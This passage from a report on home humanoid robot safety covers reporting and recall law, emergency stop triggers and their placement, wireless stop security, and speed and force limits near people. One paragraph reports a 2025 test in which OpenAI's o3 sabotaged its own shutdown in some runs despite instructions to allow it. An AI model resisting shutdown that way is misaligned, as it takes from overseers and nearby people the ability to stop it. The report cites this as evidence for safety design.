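Public descriptions of UL 3300 list collisions, stability and electrical hazards among its subjects. They do not give a stop category or a stopping time, so a buyer cannot tell from a UL 3300 mark whether the robot stops by cutting its power, holding still or sitting down. The standard's main effect may be on the CPSC, which would have little ground for writing its own rule if most manufacturers adopted the standard and it worked reasonably well.

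### The American duty to report

The law is much stricter after a sale. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report to the CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure can usually take up to ten working days to investigate. The duty to report applies even if no one has been hurt. If a home robot's contact stop failed in several homes and only furniture was damaged, the manufacturer would probably still have to report it.

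The CPSC must hold a formal hearing before it can order a recall, so it negotiates most recalls with the company. The recall of Peloton's Tread+ treadmill shows how long this can take. Peloton began receiving reports in December 2018 that the machine could pull people and objects under its rear end. In April 2021 the CPSC warned the public to stop using it in homes with small children or pets. Peloton at first called the warning misleading, then agreed to a recall in May. According to the CPSC, Peloton knew of more than 150 such incidents, including the death of a child, by the time it filed its report. In 2023 the company agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million.

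The manufacturer of a home robot would probably know more than Peloton did, since a connected robot can log every stop and collision. The reporting rule covers information that a company has or should reasonably have, so a manufacturer that collects these logs has reason to read them.

### China's proposed rules for humanoids

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced nine proposed mandatory standards for humanoid robots on December 2, 2026. One covers ethics. According to Global Times, it would require a robot to make clear that it is a machine the whole time it is running and to get the user's consent before any intimate physical contact. The standard would also limit emotional companionship and prohibit robots from encouraging emotional dependence. Users could turn off a robot's "emotional mode" with one touch.

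That switch is the only "off" function in the published accounts of the proposal, and it concerns conversation, not movement. IT Home's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) lists separate standards in the package for mechanical and electrical safety. A rule on stopping or falling would most naturally go into the mechanical standard, but the ministry has so far announced only the project. The remaining standards cover subjects such as chargers, sensitive data and logging, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026).

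The ministry is asking for comments until December 9 on whether to start the work. ABC Color reports that drafting the ethics standard would take 18 months, so the text would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest, and manufacturers usually then get time to adapt. Global Times reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to make over 100,000 in the full year. Many robots will therefore be in use before the rules apply. The humanoid makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard.

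Existing Chinese law covers home robots in a general way. The Product Quality Law prohibits unreasonable dangers to people and property, and a mandatory series of standards based on IEC 60335, the international series for household appliances, applies to machines such as vacuum cleaners. China has also adopted ISO 13482 as GB/T 36530. GB/T standards are voluntary, but according to IT Home, they become binding in practice once a regulation cites them.

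The ministry used this method in a draft rule of November 6, which would give every robot a unique identity code under a GB/T standard. A platform for humanoids had already issued codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies by May. The codes would help manufacturers find the units affected by a recall, though they do not make a robot safer. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline that aims to have those standards in place by 2028 and lists safety governance among their subjects.

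### The robot lawn mower, a product with one safe state

These laws set no numerical design requirements, so manufacturers of established products take them from standards. The IEC 60335 series has a general part for all household appliances and separate parts for specific types, such as microwave ovens and vacuum cleaners. Part 2-107 covers battery-powered robot lawn mowers, which have a dangerous moving part and work unsupervised in gardens where children play. Europe has its own version, EN 50636-2-107.

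A robotic mower's safe state is a stopped blade. If someone lifts a running mower, as a curious child might, a sensor detects the lift and the control system cuts the drive to the blade. The blade must stop within a short time, usually quoted as two seconds, and stay stopped until someone restarts the mower, which on many models requires a code. The mower must respond the same way if it tips too far. It also needs a stop button that a person can reach easily.

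A tester can check this with a mower, a lifting frame and a timer. The result is pass or fail, and two laboratories should get the same result.

At 2 metres a second, the speed that safety engineers commonly assume for a reaching hand, the child could touch the blade well before it stopped two seconds later. The stop therefore protects the child only in combination with the mower's design. The housing keeps the blade away from the edge, so the child has to lift the mower and then reach under it, which gives the blade time to slow down. Many robot mowers also have small pivoting blades that carry much less energy than the heavy bar of a conventional mower.

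The United States has had a similar but mandatory rule for walk-behind mowers since 1982. The blade must stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the handle. The CPSC justified the rule with an estimate of about 77,000 blade-contact injuries a year. Nobody holds the handle of a robot mower, so the lift sensor stops the blade instead.

The lift test also has a gap, because it covers only a mower that someone lifts. A mower can pass it and still cut a toddler's foot or a sleeping animal on the grass. In 2021 Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues ran 18 models of robot mower at dead hedgehogs. Every mower had to touch the animal before reacting, none detected the smallest juveniles, and some models caused severe damage. Stiftung Warentest, the German consumer testing foundation, has repeatedly criticised mowers that could injure a child's hand or foot. Buyers who see a safety mark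 may not realise that a mower could still cause such injuries.

### Why an open-ended robot has no equivalent test

The mower test works because the product has one main hazard, a signal that reliably goes with it, and a safe state that is safe everywhere. A stationary blade is harmless whether the mower is upright, upside down or in a flower bed. The same questions are much harder to answer for a home robot that takes spoken requests:

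| What the test has to settle | Robot lawn mower | Home robot with open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What can cause injury | The blade | The robot's weight and grip, and whatever it is holding |
| What signals the danger | Someone lifts or tilts the machine | It depends on the task; a raised arm is normal when putting away plates |
| What the safe state is | The blade stands still | It depends on posture and load; halting may be wrong with a pan of hot oil |
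| How to repeat the test | Lift the mower and time the blade | Choose tasks, objects, rooms and people to stand for all the others |

The last row describes the most serious obstacle. A laboratory could test the robot with a laundry basket, a mug of tea and a kitchen knife, but it would learn little about how the robot would hold a glass vase or an infant. The manufacturer could also tune the robot to those three objects. Learned behaviour makes choosing test objects harder still, because good results on one task are weak evidence of how the robot will perform on another.

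Even if no single test is adequate, regulators could use several narrower ones. A laboratory can measure how hard a robot presses against a dummy before it stops, how far it travels after a stop signal on a wet floor, and whether it halts when its connection drops. None of these measurements depends on why the robot was moving. Regulators could handle the remaining hazards by limiting tasks, for example by requiring a robot to refuse to carry hot liquids until its manufacturer has shown that it can do so safely. The appliance standards already do this to some extent, since each part begins by describing the product it covers.

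Research provides only part of the basis for such tests. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, fewer addressed standards, and key safety standards lag behind the technology. Knowledge about collisions and falls is therefore growing, but it still has to be turned into pass criteria.

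### Recalls and injury records

As of early December 2026, no recall of a humanoid sold for home use has turned up, nor any official record of one injuring a person at home. Videos of humanoids lurching towards spectators or thrashing on a test stand have circulated since 2025, but they come from public events and workshops and are not injury data.

This is weak evidence of safety, because very few humanoids work in homes, and those that do often have a remote operator watching. There may also be hazard reports the public doesn't know about, because American law generally prevents the CPSC from publishing a company's report until the company and the agency have agreed on a remedy or the agency has taken formal action.

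The longer history of smaller robots shows that a robot can injure someone without malfunctioning. In 2015 a South Korean woman was asleep on her floor when her robot vacuum cleaner sucked in her hair, and emergency workers had to free her. The robot was working as designed in a home where people sleep on the floor, so a manufacturer that studied only malfunctions would have missed the hazard.

The shortage of records also affects the law. The CPSC had counts of blade injuries before it regulated mowers, and the European Commission has to consider accident data when it decides which machines need an outside assessment. No comparable data exist yet for humanoids, and the first useful data will probably come from the manufacturers' own logs.

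## Who or what triggers the stop in a home

A person can stop a home robot by pressing a button on its body, using a handheld remote or a phone app, or saying "stop". The robot can also stop itself when it registers a contact, detects a person or loses a signal it should be receiving. Of these triggers, only the button and the remote are realistic candidates for an emergency stop under ISO 13850.

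| Trigger | Who can use it | What it needs | How it tends to fail | Emergency stop under ISO 13850? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | Anyone within arm's reach | Access to the right side of the robot | The robot is lying on it, or moving limbs block the way | Yes |
| Handheld remote | Whoever is holding it | A charged battery and a radio link | It is in a drawer, or the person drops it | Only alongside a fixed button on the robot |
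| Phone app | People with the app and an account | A charged, unlocked phone and usually a network | The phone is in another room, locked or offline | No, unless the maker adds dedicated hardware |
| Spoken command | Anyone whose speech the robot recognises | Working microphones and speech recognition | Noise, unclear speech, or microphones that are off | No |
| Touch or force sensing | Nobody has to act | A contact that stands out from normal effort | The contact is slow and soft, or a heavy load hides it | No, it is a protective stop |
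| Person detection | Nobody has to act | A clear view | A laundry basket or blanket hides a child | No, it is a protective stop |
| Signal-loss timer | Nobody has to act | A regular signal that can go missing | The link stays up while the robot misbehaves | No, it is an automatic stop |

### What counts as an emergency stop

ISO's *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function — Principles for design* (2015), the third edition of ISO 13850, requires that a single human action be enough to start an emergency stop. The function must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without impairing protective functions such as the release of a trapped person. The stop lasts until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not set the machine moving.

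The standard defines the emergency stop device as manually actuated. This excludes a spoken command, even though one shouted word is a single human action.

Under another clause of the ISO standard, a person should be able to press the button without first considering what the stop will do. This matters more for a home robot than for a conveyor belt. Someone who sees a humanoid leaning over a cot should not have to wonder whether the button will make it fall on the baby. The standard allows a predetermined shutdown sequence, so a humanoid could crouch before its power goes off. The standard also exempts machines if an emergency stop would not reduce their risk. A manufacturer might claim that exemption for a robot that falls when it stops, but the claim would be weak if the robot could crouch instead.

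### Reaching a button on a moving robot

*ISO13850*, the switch maker IDEC's guide to the standard, quotes the clauses on placement. The operator "and others who could need to actuate them" must be able to reach the stop buttons directly and without danger. A hand-operated button should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. The actuator is red, any background behind it is yellow, and the stop function needs at least performance level (PL) c.

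These rules suit a machine that stays in one place. On NEO, which is 1.68 metres tall, a button on the chest or upper back would be within the height range while the robot stands. If the robot falls over, the button is near the floor and possibly under the robot. If the robot presses someone against a kitchen counter from behind, a chest button is trapped between the two bodies, and a back button is hardly better because the person would have to reach round the robot to find it. Someone the robot has just hit with its arm has to reach past that arm to press the button.

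The button on the robot's body is therefore most useful to a second person who is free to move. Putting buttons on both the front and the back helps that person but does little for someone who lives alone.

A toddler can easily reach a button at 0.6 metres, so accidental presses are likely. The standard recommends preventing them through the button's location and advises against a protective collar unless other measures are impractical. The advice on collars is sound, because people in an ergonomic experiment on machine pushbuttons pressed unguarded buttons faster and missed them less often than guarded ones. But on a robot that walks around the home, few locations are both easy for a frightened adult to reach and out of a child's reach. A manufacturer would do better to accept accidental presses and make sure an unnecessary stop does no harm.

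### Remotes, phones and lost signals

A handheld remote lets someone stop the robot from across the room. ISO 13850 allows emergency stop buttons on wireless controls, but at least one must always be available on the machine itself. The manufacturer also has to prevent people from confusing active and inactive buttons, for example by lighting up the active ones. Otherwise someone might lose time in an emergency by pressing the button on a remote with a flat battery.

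People can also lose hold of a remote. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a humanoid from the Chinese Academy of Sciences kicked a remote out of an engineer's hand during a test of copying human movements. Any stop control on that remote was then on the floor near the robot's feet.

Wireless controls can stop a robot when the connection is lost. The remote continually sends valid messages, and a timer on the robot triggers a stop if they cease, whether because of distance, a flat battery or interference. Engineers call this a passive stop, whereas an active stop follows a stop message from the remote. EN 62745, the European standard for wireless machine controls, recommends a limit of 0.5 seconds without a valid signal. At its walking speed, NEO would travel 0.7 metres in that time before starting to slow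 down. After the connection returns, the machine must stay still until someone deliberately restarts it.

A draft of the standard's second edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), went to a vote that closed in February 2026. It requires at least PL c, with enough redundancy that a single fault does not disable the stop, or an equivalent grade on another scale. Damaged messages must also go undetected at less than 1% of the failure rate specified for the safety function, which means fewer than three per 100 million hours at the highest failure rate PL c allows. For a remote that sends ten messages a second, or 36,000 an hour, the chance of any one message arriving damaged and undetected must therefore be below about one in a trillion, so engineers have to add long check codes to each message.

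*Cableless control of machinery* (Bastiaans, van Leeuwen and Nagtegaal, 2024), a guideline from the Dutch technology industry federation FME, accepts an ordinary phone or tablet for a controlled stop but not for an emergency stop. For an emergency stop, the manufacturer has to verify the signal and add hardware with a proper stop button. The guideline excludes autonomous machines, so it applies to home robots only by analogy, but its reasoning carries over. A user has to find the phone, unlock it, open the app, wait for it to connect and press the right spot on flat glass, and a visitor can't do any of this.

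Bastiaans and colleagues let only one wireless device control a machine at a time. In a family with four phones, this makes sense for steering the robot, but a manufacturer could still let any of the phones stop it.

The signal-loss timer detects a broken link, but not a robot that misbehaves while the link is fine. It also helps only when losing the signal means danger, as it does when a remote employee is steering NEO. When NEO works on its own with its onboard computer, losing the Wi-Fi may not matter much, and stopping at every dropout would add little safety. A more useful timer for an autonomous robot would check for regular messages from the main computer to the safety controller, and stop the robot if the main computer froze.

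### Spoken commands and the language model

A person can give a spoken command with both hands full or from the floor, and a frightened visitor would probably try it first. But the robot has to hear and recognise the word. A toddler's pronunciation, slurred speech after a stroke, a loud television or a shout from the next room can each make this fail.

On a robot with a conversational interface, a shouted "stop" may go through five steps. The microphones record it, software separates it from the motor noise, a recogniser turns it into text, a language model interprets the text, and the motion software carries out the result. Some of these steps may run on a server, in which case the stop also depends on the home's internet connection. If each step worked 99 times in 100, about one shout in twenty would fail to stop the robot.

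The model also has to act on the command. Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, tested this in 2025 by giving language models maths problems and warning them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. The test involved no robot and o3 is now an old model, so the figure cannot be applied to a home robot, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a model to carry out its own stop.

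A manufacturer can avoid the model by putting a small recogniser for one or two spoken words on the robot, with its own connection to the safety controller. The recogniser would still miss some shouts and react to some television dialogue, so it could supplement a stop button but not replace it.

### Stops the robot starts itself

A person alone with an arm trapped may be unable to reach any control, so the robot has to detect the problem itself. Some robots detect contact through pressure-sensitive skin. Others compare the force their motors exert with the force the movement should need, and treat an unexplained difference as contact. 1X lists a torque accuracy of 2% for NEO's drives, which would suit this method, although the product page doesn't describe a contact stop.

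Contact is harder to detect when a robot is carrying a load. NEO's listed arm payload is 18 pounds (8 kg), or about 80 newtons. If the software doesn't have the weight of the laundry basket, it can misinterpret a 30-newton push against a child as the weight of a few extra towels.

If a robot has pinned someone, stopping and holding its exact position keeps that person pinned. In a home, a stop triggered by contact therefore has to make the arm back away or go slack, unless the arm is holding up something dangerous.

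Person detection can trigger a stop before any contact if the robot sees the person early enough to keep the separation distance. NEO's product page lists two fisheye cameras and no laser scanner or bumper. Cameras can cover a wide area, but they work poorly in the dark. A network trained mostly on standing adults may also miss a person lying on the floor.

### The robot that staff held down in Beijing

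In August 2026, a humanoid robot was taking part in a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing when its remote-control connection "reportedly failed", according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026). It fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while several engineers tried to hold it down and appeared to struggle to shut it off.

The Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported the incident on August 20, citing a video report by the Chinese portal Cnwest. In that account, a visitor filmed the robot collapsing and rolling around at an exhibitor's stand while staff tried and failed to bring it under control. RIA Novosti gives no cause. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists erratic thrashing among several humanoid failures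 in Beijing that month. It places the failures during preparations for the events, so the thrashing robot may be a different one.

The video is good evidence that the robot thrashed and that staff had trouble stopping it. The evidence for the lost connection is much weaker, because neither news report cites the manufacturer or an investigation. If the connection did fail, either the robot had no working signal-loss timer or its response to the timer left the limbs powered. The robot may have thrashed because its balancing software kept trying to correct its posture when it was already on its back. Staff would also have had to reach past the moving limbs to press any button on the robot's body.

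The Beijing robot had several engineers around it. In the flat described earlier, the only adult at home might be eighty years old.

Other people also ended an incident in April 2026 at Xi'an Eurasia University in Shaanxi, China. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a humanoid pulled a student into a hug during a performance and staff had to pull the robot away. Rediff's *Robot's Unexpected Hug Sparks AI Safety Debate In China* (2026) attributes the behaviour to signal interference and a possible program malfunction.

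### How people react when a robot misbehaves

Most experiments on stopping a robot by hand are laboratory studies of industrial robots. In a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, subjects pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but the arm moved towards them instead. They pressed the stop button after 0.53 seconds on average, or 1.42 seconds with two standard deviations added to allow for slower responses. In 1.42 seconds, an arm moving at 14 centimetres a second, a slow speed for programming a robot at close range, travels 20 centimetres. NEO at its walking speed would travel 2 metres.

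*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) separates the decision to press a stop button from the hand's movement to it. A person can decide wrongly by missing a real danger or by reacting to a harmless movement. The model estimates the hand's movement time with Fitts' law, under which the time depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the button's distance to its width. Doubling the button's width therefore saves as much time as halving the distance to it.

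In a pilot with nine men, the distance the arm travelled before the stop increased linearly with its speed, as it would if reaction time were roughly constant. The researchers cautioned that the results were hard to interpret for safety. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* also used nine subjects, aged 20 to 30, and recorded how often they failed to respond to an unexpected movement.

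Participants in a robot experiment who have a stop button within reach would probably stop the robot sooner than a resident who is chopping onions with her back to it. The resident might also flinch first, and a sudden jerk can itself cause an injury. For this reason, researchers ran an experiment with 29 participants to measure how often a robot's movement startled people into involuntary motion, depending on its speed and distance.

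Some people hesitate to stop a robot. Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers in a German laboratory to switch off Nao, a small humanoid, after talking with it. Of the 43 people who heard the robot plead to stay on, 13 left it running. Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people through an American office building during a simulated fire. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just seen it navigate badly. Neither robot put anyone in physical danger, so the results are weak evidence of how someone would act while a robot was crushing their arm. They are more relevant to the minutes before an injury, when a robot is behaving oddly and someone could still intervene.

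The closest evidence from real homes concerns call alarms, which older people often wear as a pendant. Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed 110 people over 90 in Cambridge, England, for a year and recorded their falls. Call alarms were widely available, but in most cases where someone lay on the floor for a long time, the person had not used one. A robot's remote that an older resident is supposed to carry would probably often go unused too.

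There appears to be no published experiment in which children or older people try to stop a misbehaving robot at home. A manufacturer could run one safely with a slow, padded robot and a staff member holding a second stop control. Until then, manufacturers have little evidence for rating a person as able to avoid harm because the robot has a stop button.

### The stop controls that makers publish

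In February 2026, 1X's product page for NEO listed a voice interface, a phone app, and remote control through the app and a VR headset. It did not mention an emergency stop or an off switch. The robot may well have both, but a prospective buyer could not tell from the page how to stop it if the Wi-Fi failed.

Unitree documents a remote stop for the G1, the small humanoid that Tau uses for cleaning. Pressing two buttons together on the handheld remote puts the motors into a damping mode, in which they resist movement while the robot sinks to the ground. A trained operator can use this, but a guest who picked up the remote would not know the combination.

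Stretch, made by the American company Hello Robot, is a slim wheeled robot with one arm that researchers have tested in the homes of people with disabilities. Tapping the illuminated button on its head pauses its motion, and holding the button for a couple of seconds lets it move again. Of these three robots, Stretch has the control that a stranger would find most easily.

We found no public description of the stop controls for Weave's Isaac 1 or PrimeBOT's personal robots. This comparison therefore covers only what companies disclose, and a poorly documented robot could have better stop controls than a well-documented one.

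### An independent stop path and its security

Mala Bhargava, a technology columnist for the Indian newspaper Mint, wrote after the Beijing incident that a home robot needs a physical off switch that works without Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot obeying a command. Bhargava is right that the switch should be independent of these, but the column also asks for it to cut the power to movement, which suits a wheeled robot better than one that falls over without power.

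An independent stop path starts at a button or a dedicated radio receiver. Two separate circuits carry the signal to the safety controller, which can stop the motors whatever the main computer is doing. If the robot has to crouch first, the safety controller supervises the crouch and removes power at the end, or earlier if the crouch goes wrong. The main computer can receive notice of a stop but cannot cancel it. The app and voice interface can remain as extra ways to request a stop.

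An attacker could try to block this path, imitate it or take over the computer next to it. Jamming the radio should only trigger the signal-loss timer, which is harmless only if the robot can stop safely in any posture. In a replay attack, someone records the remote's normal messages and plays them back after the owner switches the remote off, so the robot keeps moving. A counter and a cryptographic code in each message let the receiver reject old ones. The IEC draft has a cybersecurity clause and grades protection against jamming and replay.

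One robot used in homes has already had a flaw that gave attackers access to its main computer. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1. It let someone nearby take complete control, and an infected robot could infect others within range. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had fixed most of the problems and would release updates. If the app, voice interface and remote all run through such a computer, an attacker who controls it can disable all three. The safety controller therefore needs its own software, which the main computer cannot change.

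According to a summary in the iTeh Standards catalogue, the EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to take proportionate measures against malicious interference that affects safety. The IEC draft also requires measures to prevent unauthorised use, such as a key or an access code. A home robot should require a code to start or reset it, but never to stop it, because the person who most needs to stop it may be a guest who doesn't know the code.

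## Speed, distance and force limits around people at home

A moving robot can avoid hurting people nearby either by stopping before it touches them, which takes space, or by limiting its speed and force so that contact does no harm. Most homes don't have enough space for a robot to stop in time, so home robots rely mainly on limiting speed and force. These limits come largely from experiments on healthy adults.

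### How much room a stop needs

The position of the factory light curtain followed from a formula in ISO 13855, the standard on positioning protective devices:

S = K × T + C

S is the separation distance, and K is the person's approach speed, 1.6 metres a second for walking or 2 for a reaching hand. T is the time from detection until the machine stops, including sensor delay, safety controller delay and braking. C allows for the part of the body that gets past the sensor before it responds. It is 128 mm for a light curtain that detects anything at least 30 mm wide, and 850 mm, about the length of an arm, for beams that detect only a person's trunk.

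For a walking robot in a kitchen, T might be 1.1 seconds. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the calculated worst case for a Unitree G1 in a test cell. In that time, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.76 metres. If the robot is also walking towards the person, at NEO's listed 1.4 metres a second, it covers up to another 1.54 metres. They therefore need about 3.3 metres between them, or more than 4 metres with the allowance for an outstretched arm.

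This sum does not account for how the robot slows down. Ding and colleagues add a separate braking distance to the robot's share, which makes the total longer. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has a new formula for moving machines that gives a shorter total. Pilz, a German maker of safety equipment, says in its guide *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* that the formula subtracts the distance a machine saves by braking. If the robot lost speed evenly over the last second, its share would fall to 0.84 metres and the total to 2.6 metres.

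Even 2.6 metres is too much for many homes. The National Kitchen and Bath Association, an American trade body, recommends 1.07 metres between facing counters for one cook and 1.22 metres for two. American model building rules allow hallways as narrow as 0.91 metres, which leaves no room to step aside. A robot and a resident entering a three-metre hallway from opposite ends would already be too close by the simple sum.

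These figures show that the distance depends more on the response time than on the robot's speed. They leave out C and any credit for braking, and the 0.4 seconds is assumed for a wheeled robot that can brake hard without falling over.

| Response time | Robot's speed towards the person | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s | Standing still | 1.8 m |
| 1.1 s | 0.5 m/s | 2.3 m |
| 1.1 s | 1.4 m/s | 3.3 m |
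| 0.4 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.8 m |
| 0.4 s | 1.4 m/s | 1.2 m |

A slow wheeled robot could therefore keep its distance in some kitchens if it saw the person in time. The light curtain in the G1's cell responds in 11 milliseconds, and a home robot that has to recognise a person in a camera image will probably take longer. A robot that has to stay 0.8 metres away from people also cannot hand someone a plate or dry dishes at the same counter. The formula does not cover a robot toppling onto someone, because ISO (2024) excludes gravity falls.

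### How fast a robot may touch someone

Factories where people work beside robots without a fence can use power and force limiting, which allows a robot to touch a worker as long as the force and pressure stay below a limit for each part of the body. ISO published the limits in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and carried them over unchanged into ISO 10218-2, the standard on industrial robot applications, in 2025. ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to non-industrial robots, although ISO notes that its principles "can be useful to other areas of robotics". A manufacturer of home robots can therefore use the limits, but has to justify them for the people in a home.

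To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the soft tissue at the point of contact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the steps:

1. The robot, with effective mass M, meets a person with effective mass m at speed v. Effective mass is the share of the whole mass that takes part in the collision.
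2. The tissue compresses until both move at the same speed, which is Mv / (M + m) because momentum is conserved.
3. The kinetic energy lost by that moment, ½v² × Mm / (M + m), is now in the compressed tissue.
4. A spring of stiffness k under a force F holds F² / 2k of energy. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed.

v = F × √((1/M + 1/m) / k)

The force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, so the peak is the same whether or not the robot then bounces off. Some earlier derivations assumed no bounce.

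For the chest, DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German accident insurers, gives a limit of 140 newtons for lasting contact and doubles it to 280 newtons for a brief impact. It gives the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. ISO/TS 15066 sets the chest's effective mass at 40 kg, and takes the robot's as half its moving mass plus its load. An empty-handed robot of 30 kg, NEO's weight, therefore counts as 15 kg:

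v = 280 × √((1/15 + 1/40) / 25,000) ≈ 0.54 metres a second

That is well under half of NEO's walking speed. At 1.4 metres a second, the same model gives a peak force of about 730 newtons, 2.6 times the limit. The true speed limit may be lower, because the rule of counting half the robot's mass suits an arm on a fixed base, and a walking robot moves its whole body. If all 30 kg counted, the permitted speed would be 0.43 metres a second.

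The formula uses relative speed, so a person who walks into a stationary 30 kg robot at 1.6 metres a second exceeds the limit, as they would by walking into a door frame. Only a softer robot surface can reduce the force of that collision.

The limit varies considerably across the body. The table below lists forces from DGUV and speeds calculated with the formula. The 15 kg column represents the whole robot, and the 2 kg column represents a light forearm swinging on its own.

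| Part of the body | Force limit, brief impact | Permitted speed, 15 kg | Permitted speed, 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 220 N | 0.67 m/s | 1.59 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 0.54 m/s | 1.28 m/s |
| Lower leg | 260 N | 0.30 m/s | 0.76 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 0.13 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

The face has no doubled limit for brief impacts, so the table uses its limit for lasting contact. DGUV tells engineers to arrange the workplace so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head, and says it must never touch the eyes or larynx. A factory can do this by keeping the arm low over a bench, but it is nearly impossible in a home because the robot's hands work at about the height of a two-year-old's face.

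Stopping on contact cannot soften the initial impact, because a robot can hardly detect the touch and brake before the force peaks. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a pendulum at volunteers' upper arms and thighs, and the force peaked on average 28 to 41 milliseconds after contact. The peak force therefore depends on the robot's speed, weight and softness when it hits.

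A speed cap therefore needs the same reliability as a stop. DGUV asks for PL d and lets testers rely on a limit only if it is a safety function. Under that rule, unless a safety function kept NEO slower, a laboratory would have to test it at its top speed of 6.2 metres a second. At that speed, the model's peak force is more than eleven times the chest limit.

A low speed cap is only a small inconvenience to the owner. At 0.5 metres a second, a robot takes 20 seconds to cross a ten-metre flat instead of about seven. Since a robot may not detect a child behind a sofa, the sensible default is to keep the cap on whenever anyone is at home, not just when the robot detects a person nearby.

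### Trapped against a wall or counter

A person hit in open space moves away, which absorbs part of the robot's energy. Someone with their back to a kitchen counter cannot move, so nearly all the energy goes into their body. *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) points out that ISO/TS 15066 handles trapping only by lowering the permitted force, without changing the energy calculation. The paper recommends treating the trapped person as an immovable mass, which removes the term for the person's mass, 1/m, from the formula.

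For the 15 kg case and the chest, this gives 0.46 metres a second if the first peak may reach 280 newtons, and 0.23 metres a second if the force must never exceed 140 newtons. DGUV accepts a short peak up to the higher limit if the lasting force stays below the lower one. ISO/TS 15066 defines a brief contact as one lasting less than half a second. A robot that walks into someone standing against a counter therefore has about half a second to stop pushing, but the G1 in the test cell took up to a second to stop moving after receiving the signal.

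The collision model does not account for the way motors make trapping worse. Contact in open space ends almost at once, but a robot that traps someone on its way to the sink can keep pushing for as long as its software commands the movement. The force its motors can produce then matters more than its speed, so manufacturers have to limit force as well as speed. According to DGUV, factory workers also need a means of freeing themselves, and any trapping that engineers cannot prevent should affect only the hands and arms. A home robot would have to meet the same conditions around sofas, door frames and cots, in a layout its designers cannot plan.

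Lasting contact can also be deliberate, as when a robot steadies someone getting out of a chair. Zanella and colleagues say current methods do not adequately cover such contact, because the risk also depends on how long the contact lasts and how often it recurs.

### Where the limits come from

According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the German accident insurers' research institute first compiled the limits as a recommendation. The pressure and force limits have different origins.

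The pressure limits come from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. DGUV says the limits correspond to the third quartile of the results, which means three quarters of the measured pain thresholds were lower. At the limit, a typical healthy adult will feel mild pain, and a sensitive person will feel more.

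The force limits come from a review of 180 published sources and are meant to prevent even minor injury. The doubling of these limits for brief impacts is based on two older papers, one on pain tolerance and one on crushing. DGUV considers all these figures sufficiently conservative. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls most of the limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature.

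Behrens and colleagues measured new pain thresholds in 112 people at 28 places on the body. To test trapping, an operator slowly pushed a rod against the volunteer, who released it with a hand switch as soon as it hurt. To test impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same spot repeatedly, a little faster each time. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense up before a blow. The study confirmed that men and women have different thresholds in some parts of the body, so setting a single limit requires assuming a certain mix of men and women. The team's doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because an impact there might damage nerves.

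Fraunhofer IFF (2021), which ran these experiments, used its data to calculate limits for all 29 body parts in ISO/TS 15066. However, ISO kept the older limits in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2.

South Korean researchers have run several similar experiments, all on men. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 men at 15 places on the body. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 healthy men at 29 places, recording both when pressure began to hurt and the most pain they could bear. The 2024 pendulum study tested 37 men aged 19 to 32 and found that a narrow edge usually caused pain at a lower force than a rounded surface. The team doubted that one force limit per body part would be enough for robots of different shapes.

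### Children and frail people

No comparable impact experiment on children or frail older people was found. The 2024 pendulum study excluded anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma or a muscle or bone disorder, so many people over 80 would have been ineligible. *The influence of contact body size*, a study meant to help build a collision dummy, reports that pain thresholds also depend on body mass and are markedly lower in obese people.

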